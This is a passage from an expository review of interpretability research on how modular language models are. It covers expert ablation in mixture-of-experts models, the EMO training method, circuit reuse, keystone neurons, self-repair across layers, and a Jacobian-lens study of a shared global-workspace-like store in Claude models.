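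These neurons were concentrated in some experts but did not fill them. For each kind of text, Zhou and colleagues identified the experts that contained more than their share of the neurons selected only for that kind. These experts made up 13 to 23 percent of the total and held 66 to 83 percent of those neurons. The router also used them more for that kind of text, although they contained neurons for other kinds too. Mixture-of-experts models, like ordinary dense models, have specialised neurons, but the boundaries between experts only roughly follow those between subjects. This may explain why some researchers find subject specialisation and others don't.

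Some of the models compared were post-trained, but the pattern probably forms during pretraining. In three model families with released intermediate versions, the ranking of neurons by importance hardly changed between consecutive versions during post-training (a correlation of at least 0.997). It changed more during pretraining, where the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94.

### Removing groups of experts

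Routing shows which experts a model uses for a subject, but not whether it needs them. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that in each of three models, a small group of experts received most of the routing on every subject. Such experts may not be indispensable. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) reports that removing the experts that different kinds of text shared most in Command A+, up to 32 of 128, lowered accuracy on a general exam by only about 11 percentage points.

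Salomone and colleagues also used ablation to look for separable specialists. They chose 16 experts for each of six areas (maths, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and set the criteria in advance. Removing a group had to damage its own area more than removing 16 random experts did, and it could damage any comparable area at most a third as much as its own.

Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats and on English by 0.43. Removing the Spanish group raised the loss on Spanish by 1.29 nats and on Arabic by 0.43, which is almost exactly a third. Removing the code group raised the loss on code by 0.49 nats and on maths by 0.17, just over the limit of a third.

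A limit of one third is arbitrary, and removing one of these groups harmed its own area roughly three times as much as any other. This is fair evidence that the groups specialise, but not that they are cleanly separated. The result also depended on the measure. Removing the maths group lowered accuracy by 16 points on maths problems and by 11 on the general exam, which suggests that both rely on some of the same components for reasoning. But these tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

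### EMO: one pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the pretraining so that experts would divide by subject. They assumed that most documents stay on one subject, and made all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. In each layer, the procedure works as follows:

1. Average the router's probabilities for each expert over all the tokens in the document.
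2. Put the d experts with the highest averages in the pool.
3. Set the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. For each token, run the eight experts with the highest remaining probabilities.

The training procedure picks a random pool size d for each document, from eight up to the full number of experts, so that the finished model can work with pools of different sizes. It also balances the use of experts across many documents, which encourages different documents to use different pools without requiring subject labels.

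The researchers compared EMO with a standard model of the same design. Both have 14 billion parameters, of which they use 1 billion per token, and 128 experts per layer, one of them shared. Both were trained on a trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase, and neither had post-training. The table gives the full models' scores in percent, then roughly how many points they lost when the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to each exam subject.

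| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Loss with 32 of 128 experts | 10 | 1 |
| Loss with 16 of 128 experts | 15 | 3 |

The full EMO model was slightly worse than the full standard model on four of the five tests, though Wang, Bhagia and Min describe them as equally good. The difference is much larger when each model uses only a subset of its experts. A loss of 15 points would leave the standard model at about 27 percent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25. With 16 experts, EMO still scored 39.9 percent. To find the right experts for a subject, the researchers ranked them by how much weight the router gave them on sample questions. A single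 prompt with a few worked examples was enough for this ranking.

Tokens from 12,000 documents were grouped by how the router distributed them among the experts. In the standard model, the groups corresponded to prepositions, proper names or definite articles, so the tokens of one document were scattered over many groups. In EMO, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and music, and most tokens in a document fell into the same group. A language model wrote the descriptions of these groups. Across 24 categories of web page labelled by people, the experts used also differed much more between categories in EMO than in the standard model.

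### What EMO implies about ordinary pretraining

EMO's constraint added a great deal, which is good evidence that ordinary pretraining doesn't produce groups of experts that can each handle a subject without the others. If it did, the constraint would have added little. Small-batch balancing probably doesn't explain the difference, because the standard model seems to have used the same broader balancing as EMO.

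The evidence that the standard model's experts don't specialise by subject at all is weaker. The test measures whether a group of experts can work without the others, and experts can specialise without meeting that requirement. Suppose the model had experts for maths but also needed one for prepositions. Removing the preposition expert could ruin its answers to maths problems even though the maths experts were intact.

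EMO's training had also often restricted it to a small pool of experts, so some of its resilience could have nothing to do with subjects. But its accuracy quickly fell towards chance when the researchers kept random experts instead of relevant ones, so it matters which experts remain. Small subsets also did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch on a miscellaneous category of exam questions, which the researchers left out of their averages. This is what one would expect if each subset lacks knowledge of other subjects.

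Another experiment applied the document pools only in the final 50 billion tokens, after the standard model had trained on a trillion. With 32 experts, this model lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for the standard model. This suggests that either ordinary pretraining had already organised the experts partly by subject or experts can reorganise quickly, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. All of these results come from models of one fairly small size.

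EMO's nearly unchanged scores as a full model also suggest that whether experts are divided by subject or in some other way makes little difference to how well a model predicts the next token. A pretrained model can evidently have separable subject specialists, even if ordinary training doesn't usually produce them.

These specialists still depend on common parts, because every extracted subset keeps all the attention heads and the shared expert. They are also not fully interchangeable. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a 32-expert subset further on its own, then put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the subset had alone.

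## How isolated are the specialised parts from one another?

When Han and colleagues interfered with the neurons for one domain, accuracy in other domains fell by only 2.5 points on average. Choosing "stands" over "stand", for example, evidently doesn't need the neurons used for subtraction. But each prompt in that test belonged to a single domain, so the result doesn't show whether the two groups of neurons affect each other when a text needs both, as a word problem does. To test for isolation, researchers need to look for parts that serve several tasks and check whether changing one part alters what other parts do.

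### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small includes attention heads that copy a name to the output. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether such heads also serve a task that doesn't involve names. They used GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 384 heads. In this task, the model reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. Each prompt also contains one solved example.

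Path patching showed that the model solves the colour task in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and where.
2. Content-gatherer heads carry information about the question to the last token, including which object it concerns.
3. Mover heads attend to the three colours and copy the one that gets the most attention.

The circuits for the name task and the colour task use largely the same heads, except at the step that directs the mover heads. S-inhibition heads direct them away from the wrong name in the first task, while content gatherers direct them towards the right colour in the second. The two circuits together contain 32 heads, 25 of which (78 percent) belong to both. Circuits of this size would share about two heads if their heads were drawn at random from the whole model.

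GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. The three S-inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so their signal didn't help. When the experimenters forced these heads, and a negative mover head that had been nearly inactive, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

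This intervention required knowing the right answer in advance, so the high accuracy is less informative than the effect on the other heads. Correcting the S-inhibition heads made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and contribute about three times as much to the right answer. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore works for colours as well as for names.

These results are evidence against separate modules for names and for colours, but they are compatible with a module for an operation that many tasks use, such as choosing one of several words in the text. Not every pair of tasks shares heads, however. Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose a later year has practically nothing in common with its indirect-object circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), a later study of reuse, concludes that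 researchers should presume neither that reuse will hold in a new setting nor that it will fail.

### Does removing one task's circuit spare the others?

Two circuits can share a part because both tasks use the same method, or because every task needs that part. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for the second possibility with six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. Their five models had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The procedure was as follows:

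1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, estimate how much every part contributes to the answer, and keep the top 10 percent.
2. Define the task's circuit as the parts that appear on at least half of these lists.
3. Set that circuit to zero and measure the loss of accuracy on new examples of the task.
4. Measure the loss on the same task when removing each of the other five tasks' circuits instead, and subtract the average of these losses from the first.

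The result, called the specificity gap, is zero if removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task no more than removing another task's circuit does. The researchers first treated each attention head and each whole MLP layer as one part, then repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG, a refined version of Han and colleagues' attribution method.

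| Model | Heads and MLP layers, set to zero | Neurons, set to zero | Neurons, set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained | 0.4 | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, post-trained | 1.1 | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained | −0.6 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 0.2 | 26.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, post-trained | 2.7 | 43.5 | 44.1 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were not task-specific at all, which is less surprising given that Gemma 2 2B has only 234 such parts. The top 10 percent contains about 24 parts, and nearly all of these were MLP layers. The model has only 26 MLP layers, so removing any task's circuit removes most of them, which would ruin almost any ability.

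A second attribution method, RelP, selected fewer MLP layers in the Gemma models and produced gaps of about 13 points in them, but the gaps in the other three models were still close to zero. The circuits also depended heavily on the method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers had an overlap (IoU) of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

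Li and Subramani also removed only the heads and MLP layers that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Even this usually hurt other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained those parts. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive parts made the model lose 95 percent of its accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

Neurons were much more specific. When the researchers set neurons to their average activity, the gaps in the pretrained models were almost as large as those in their post-trained versions. This suggests that pretraining alone produces most of this specificity. The result provides part of the comparison missing from Han and colleagues' study, though with smaller models and fewer tasks.

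Neurons can be specific to one task and still affect others. In pretrained Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuits for addition and the other tasks barely overlap, but setting another task's neurons to zero removed more than a quarter of the model's addition accuracy. Setting addition's own neurons to zero removed all of it. Some of the smaller loss may be general damage from zeroing about 2,200 neurons. The gap between the two losses was larger when the researchers used average values instead of zeros, which fits this explanation.

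The neuron circuits were also inconsistent. Typically, only 4 percent of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89 percent for heads and MLP layers. On the indirect-object task, removing the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features suggests why. Removing the 256 features common to most examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each example's most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

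### Neurons that every ability needs

Another way to test for isolation is to search for shared neurons. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, gave models one prompt for each of four abilities (general knowledge, maths, code and multilingual tasks) and looked for neurons, including channels in the attention layers, that were among the most active on all four prompts. In Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, switching off 126 such neurons, about 0.01 percent of the total, reduced accuracy to zero on benchmarks for all four abilities. Switching off 126 random neurons had little effect on three of the benchmarks, but one maths score fell from 94 to 64 percent.

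Only 30 of the 1.2 million neurons in the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B were keystone neurons. In most model families, the pretrained and post-trained versions shared many of their keystone neurons, so these neurons seem to form largely in pretraining. In Gemma 3, however, the two versions shared far fewer.

Keystone neurons limit how separable any ability can be, but they are weaker evidence that the specialised parts exchange information. A power cut would close both a hospital's radiology department and its pharmacy, even if neither consulted the other. However, these neurons do more than supply a constant signal. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, replacing their activity with its average did as much damage as switching them off, so later parts of the model depend on how that activity varies from token to token.

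### Later layers compensate for missing ones

Ablation can understate a part's role because other parts make up for the loss, as happened with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It compared two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it can react.

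For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

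In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, because the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3. Ablation alone would therefore underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

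When a later part of a model compensates for the removal of an earlier one, that is evidence against isolation, because the later part's contribution must depend on the earlier part's output. If the later part always contributed the same amount, that amount would already be included in the original score and could not make up for the loss.

Some of the reaction comes from the model's rescaling of the residual stream rather than from other specialists. Before the unembedding, the model rescales the stream to a standard size. Ablating a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including the other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of the repair to this effect. The repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original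 loss.

McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as "relatively loosely coupled", because ablating one attention layer noticeably changed the direct effects of only a few later ones. That sounds like Simon's near-decomposability. But they acknowledge that the layers that compensated may also have replaced information that even later layers needed. If so, the layers are more tightly coupled than they appear.

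Layers also react to one another in an undamaged model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the next layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. If the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

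Consecutive layers could produce opposite outputs because of a common cause, so the researchers changed the size of one layer's contribution and observed how the next layer responded. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes supplied some of what was missing, especially early in the network. The next layer cancels the contribution almost completely along some directions and adds to it along others.

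Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add both "thousand" and "million" before it is clear how large the number is. They did not test this explanation directly. The pattern appeared during the pretraining of the OLMo models, so it doesn't require post-training. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so GPT-2, the source of many well-known circuits, may be unrepresentative in this respect.

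A layer contains parts of many abilities, so close interaction between layers doesn't prove that the abilities interact. But because layers interact closely, a specialised part that spans several of them is unlikely to be strictly encapsulated.

### Amplifying arithmetic neurons

In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) give more direct evidence that abilities interact. They looked for neurons in GPT-2 medium that were more active on arithmetic than on neutral text, and multiplied the output of 15 of them in layer 8 by 2.5. Poetry fluency fell by 8 to 12 percentage points, but amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic.

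The asymmetry makes sense given the order of the layers. Fifteen layers follow layer 8, and a change there can affect all of them. Only two follow layer 21, and the model may have finished most of the arithmetic by then. If so, the arithmetic neurons affect the parts that produce poetry but aren't affected by them.

This is a single small experiment on an old model, and its report leaves important questions open. Akhtar and colleagues don't include fluency among the four measures they define. It can't simply be the probability of the right token, because that started below 7 percent for two of the three poetry tasks. They also write that the same intervention has almost no effect on poetry when applied at layer 8. They may mean amplifying poetry neurons there instead of arithmetic ones, but the two statements are hard to reconcile as written. For the interference test, they describe no comparison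 with 15 random neurons from the same layer, so the damage may have nothing to do with arithmetic. The result is plausible, but it adds little to the case against isolation until someone repeats it with clearer measures.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers often check that they have located a fact or skill by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that where a fact seems to be located does not predict where editing it works best. They argue that the check is incomplete, because a successful edit doesn't show that editing works better where the evidence for the location is stronger, or that no other place would work as well.

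The residual stream likely explains this finding. An edit can change an answer just by adding something to the stream that later parts will use, and it can do this at many layers. A successful edit made away from where a fact is stored might therefore override the fact without altering it. The finding undermines the use of successful edits as evidence for isolated stores of knowledge, though facts may still have particular locations.

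Ji and colleagues trained models further on maths while updating only their keystone neurons, which every ability uses. The models improved at maths at least as much as when training updated every parameter, and they kept more of their other abilities. One ability can therefore improve through changes to shared neurons. However, editing a shared part can also have side effects, just as further training on one narrow task can change a model's general behaviour.

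### Why the size of the gap varies so much

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence for both separate functions and entanglement. It compares damaged language models with people who have lost language abilities after a brain injury. Targeted damage singled out circuits for distinct language functions, such as grammatical fluency, but the paper still describes the architecture as "densely entangled".

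Han and colleagues found ten times as much damage within domains as across them, while Li and Subramani found almost no difference for heads and MLP layers. These results are also compatible, and the most obvious reason is that the parts differ in size. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons with different specialities, so removing the whole layer damages many abilities even if the neurons inside it are specific.

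The results also depend on how broadly researchers group tasks and which ones they compare. Han and colleagues place addition and logic in the same domain, formal reasoning, so they would count damage that spreads from one to the other as damage within a domain. Li and Subramani treat the two as unrelated tasks, so the same damage makes the circuits look less specific. Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that seemed to need the same operation, and would probably have found fewer shared heads if they had compared agreement with arithmetic.

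How isolated the parts appear also depends on the threshold for including a neuron. Han and colleagues used the top 0.1 percent in their main test, and damage across domains rose sharply when they used 5 percent. The circuits that Li and Subramani found in pretrained Gemma 2 2B contained about 0.9 percent of its MLP neurons on average, which may be one reason disabling them did more damage to other tasks. The selection method also affects which neurons a small set contains. Keystone neurons are strongly active on every kind of prompt and their activity varies relatively little, so selecting neurons with minimal pairs would probably miss many of them.

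Parts in late layers tend to look more isolated than parts in early ones, because less of the network remains for them to affect. In the Chinchilla model, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, which means their influence on the answer passed through later parts. For the last few layers, nearly all the effect was direct.

How severe the damage appears also depends on how researchers measure it. Without its keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B scored zero on all four benchmarks, but its average loss on general web text rose by only about 0.22 nats, which alone would make the neurons seem fairly unimportant. Accuracy can also understate damage. In the indirect-object task, an ablation that halved GPT-2 small's score difference would reduce its odds in favour of the right name from about 35:1 to about 6:1, but the model would still usually answer correctly. Small losses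 of accuracy across domains may therefore come with larger changes in the probabilities.

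## Is there a shared store that many parts of the model use?

When later layers make up for the loss of an earlier one, information must be passing between them. This doesn't establish that they use a shared store, because each piece of information could be useful to only one part of the model. A shared store would be like a patient's chart, where any department can use a radiologist's result, rather than a phone call from the radiologist to one surgeon.

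Every later part of the model can read the residual stream. But each part could still write to it in a form that only one other part can use. The stream is a shared store only if many parts use information written in a common form.

### Global workspace theory

The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It explains conscious access by a store that otherwise isolated specialists share. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version that assigns the store to particular neurons with long-range connections. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the brain selects a piece of information and broadcasts it to all the specialists, such as those for vision, language and movement, so that any of them can act on it. For example, someone who consciously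 notices a smell of burning can mention it, remember the toast or walk to the kitchen.

The workspace has a limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit. Information also enters it abruptly. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, the activity it caused either spreads widely and persists, which Dehaene and Naccache call ignition, or dies away. A stimulus at the threshold can produce either outcome on different trials.

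This is a theory of consciousness, but researchers can test what it implies about information flow without deciding whether a language model has experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a workspace in Claude models. People are supposed to be able to put the contents of a workspace into words, so the researchers first identified activity that disposes a model to say a particular word, now or later. They then tested whether this activity has the other properties of a workspace.

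Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

1. Take the vector h in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Calculate how much each number in the final layer's vector would change per unit of change in each number in h, both at position t and at every later position t′. These rates form a table called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over positions and over 1,000 texts similar to pretraining data. The result is a single matrix for the layer, J_ℓ.
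3. Multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix, W_U. Each row of the product is the J-lens vector for one token. The row for "spider" is the direction in which activity at layer ℓ most raises the score of "spider", on average.

In symbols, with the average taken over t, t′ ≥ t and texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The second formula gives the reading for a vector h. The reading is a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model output. "Norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

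The averaging matters because activity can make a word more probable for reasons specific to one text. For example, if a text tells the model to answer "yes" when the animal is a dog, activity that represents a dog makes "yes" more probable. Few other texts contain such a rule, so averaging removes the link to "yes" and keeps the general link between the activity and the word "dog".

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any activity. The J-space includes only the activity that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. It is therefore a collection of many small regions instead of one subspace.

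In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. They explained less than 10 percent more of the variance in the model's activity than the same number of random vectors would. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens shows mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the next token. In between, it often lists concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

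### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal before it can give the number. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word.

To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activity contained and exchanged the two amounts. If it contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", for example, the new activity would be:

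h′ = h − 2.5 v(spider) + 2.5 v(ant)

Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, which need one unstated intermediate fact, and replaced each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. A swap succeeded if the model's first choice became the answer that fitted the replacement. This happened in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely confusing the model would rarely produce the right new answer, so these rates are good evidence that the models use the intermediate concept.

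The failures are harder to interpret because the concept's true direction may not match the vector for any single token, or the model may also represent the concept in another way that the swap doesn't change.

The "ant" vector could also contain a little of the answer, "6". In that case the swap would supply the answer directly, and no later part of the model would need to look up how many legs an ant has. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swapping intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model evidently uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

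Longer chains show a similar order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 a little deeper in the network, and 49 only in the final layers.

Other activity that represents a spider might work equally well in these swaps, so they don't show that the J-space is special. To test this, the researchers constructed concept vectors without using the lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts about the same concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part. The table shows how often the swaps succeeded in two tests. In the first, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it. A swap succeeded in this test if the new item became one of the model's five most probable answers.

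| What the experimenters swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the vectors' variance in the naming test and 10 to 15 percent in the two-hop test. The rest had less effect, and most of that effect disappeared when the experimenters prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. For these tasks, the model seems to depend on a small part of what it represents.

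### The same swap in different questions

Information is broadcast only if more than one part of the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took several questions about France, such as its capital, main language and continent, and made the same swap in each, replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector. The model answered with the capital, language and continent of China. The same swap could not have changed all these answers if each kind of question had used its own separate representation of the country.

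The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. It used four kinds of question for each category, 16 in all, and 12 swaps for each kind. The right new answer came first in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number to 101.

The success rate depended on how strongly the original concept was present in the J-space. Countries had the strongest presence and gave the most reliable swaps, while number words had a weak presence and gave unreliable ones. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words. The evidence for broadcast is therefore much stronger for countries than for numbers. The questions about France are all requests for facts, so their success doesn't show that arithmetic and social reasoning, for example, use the same store.

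In another example, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When they replaced the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". A module that handled Chinese in isolation from English should not have been affected by this change.

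*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects outside experts' responses to the work, which Anthropic invited and published. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads research on how language models work internally at Google DeepMind, gives a plausible reason for a common format. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which of them the text will require. Many later circuits might need "basketball", and many names might lead to it, so it is efficient to represent it in the same direction each time.

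His argument also allows for private channels. If only one circuit reads what another writes, the two don't need a direction that other parts can use.

### What still works without the J-space

The model does some tasks without using the J-space, even when the J-space contains the relevant information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then replaced the passage's language with another in the J-space at the question's tokens. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

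"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so a concept can be present in the J-space without the model necessarily using it there. The swap also left the passage unaltered, and the model could still attend to it. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the label at the question to continue the text, but it doesn't identify what the model uses instead.

Given text with lines of about equal width, the model can continue it and break the lines in roughly the right place, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. In one test, no numbers appeared in the lens while the model did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every position did not move the line breaks. When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked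 for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

The machinery that breaks lines comes fairly close to Fodor's description of a module. It works without the J-space, and its intermediate result doesn't normally appear there. But this isolation isn't fixed, because asking the model a question can bring the same information into the shared store.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content by deleting the activity along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a narrower or wider range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most probable next tokens, so that the deletion would affect its reasoning and not simply prevent it from saying the answer.

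Even the heaviest version barely affected Sonnet 4.5's ability to answer multiple-choice exam questions, find an answer in a passage, or judge whether a review was positive or a sentence was grammatical. Its accuracy on two-hop questions fell nearly to zero. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers, sonnets and trivia questions fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Most predictions in ordinary text changed much less than answers to two-hop questions did.

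The researchers describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible. The division isn't entirely convincing, because both groups include recalling facts. The model could still pick the right answer from a list but had trouble supplying one to a trivia question. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. This makes sense if written text can replace the internal store. Written steps also overcome a limit of the architecture. A result from a late layer can't reach an earlier layer at the same position, and attention can't carry it there, because attention also uses only what earlier layers have produced. The model has to write the result down before its early layers can use it. So only later parts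 of the model can read what a given part writes to the store.

### Broadcast in the weights

The swaps show effects on particular questions. Gurnee and colleagues also examined whether the weights are suited to spreading J-space content more generally. For a direction v, they measured how strongly the next MLP layer responds:

gain = size of the MLP's output for v / median size of its output for random directions

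For J-lens vectors, the gain rose from about 1 in the early layers to roughly 10 in the middle layers, then fell near the end. The gain for single neurons' output directions stayed near 1. Gain is measured by feeding the MLP one direction at a time, but real activity combines many, so it is only a rough guide to how the layer behaves on text.

Attention has to carry the content from one position to another. The researchers ranked the attention heads in the middle layers by how strongly and how faithfully they transmit J-lens vectors, then switched off the top 1 percent and compared the 25 highest-ranked tokens in the lens before and after. In the layers most affected, 67 percent of those tokens remained, compared with 86 percent when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent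 for the random heads.

Removing the same heads had a much larger effect on a task that depends on the J-space. The experimenters added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read a message, and later asked the model whether it had detected an inserted thought. Removing the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 percent to 9 percent, while removing the random heads didn't reduce it.

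In another commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, doubt that these results prove a common mechanism. The lens selects directions that can influence later tokens, so it is likely to find influential directions even if each works through a different mechanism. They also point out that the scores for attention heads are averages, and that the heads might transmit only part of the J-space, or transmit it imperfectly.

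This objection weakens the evidence from the weights more than the evidence from the swaps. A direction could easily have a large effect because of how the researchers chose it, but that alone is much less likely to explain why the "China" vector produces the right capital, language and continent.

### How much fits in at once

Twenty-five active vectors seems like a lot for a limited workspace, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that many of these vectors could be different words for aspects of the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had read were present in the lens at any time across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in a single layer. When all 80 words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model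 had read the first few, including animals it had not yet read. The J-space seems to have represented the category through its members. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

Dehaene and Naccache also objected to an early draft because it had not shown ignition. The researchers then took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the embedding of the country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, gradually shifting the proportions from one to the other. In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, the activity was close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

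This is similar to ignition, but the switch also appeared in the model's overall activity, so it isn't unique to the J-space. In another test, the model had trouble solving multi-step arithmetic problems in the J-space while representing another concept there. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space's capacity is limited but consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of people.

They describe two differences between the model and the brain that matter for modularity. First, in their theory, a dedicated type of neuron forms the workspace, while the J-space consists of directions in the activity of ordinary units that also carry the model's other information. A search for specialised neurons could therefore miss the J-space, as in the rotated layer. Second, loops in the brain keep information active and return it to the processors it came from, but a transformer has no such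 loops within a single pass through its layers.

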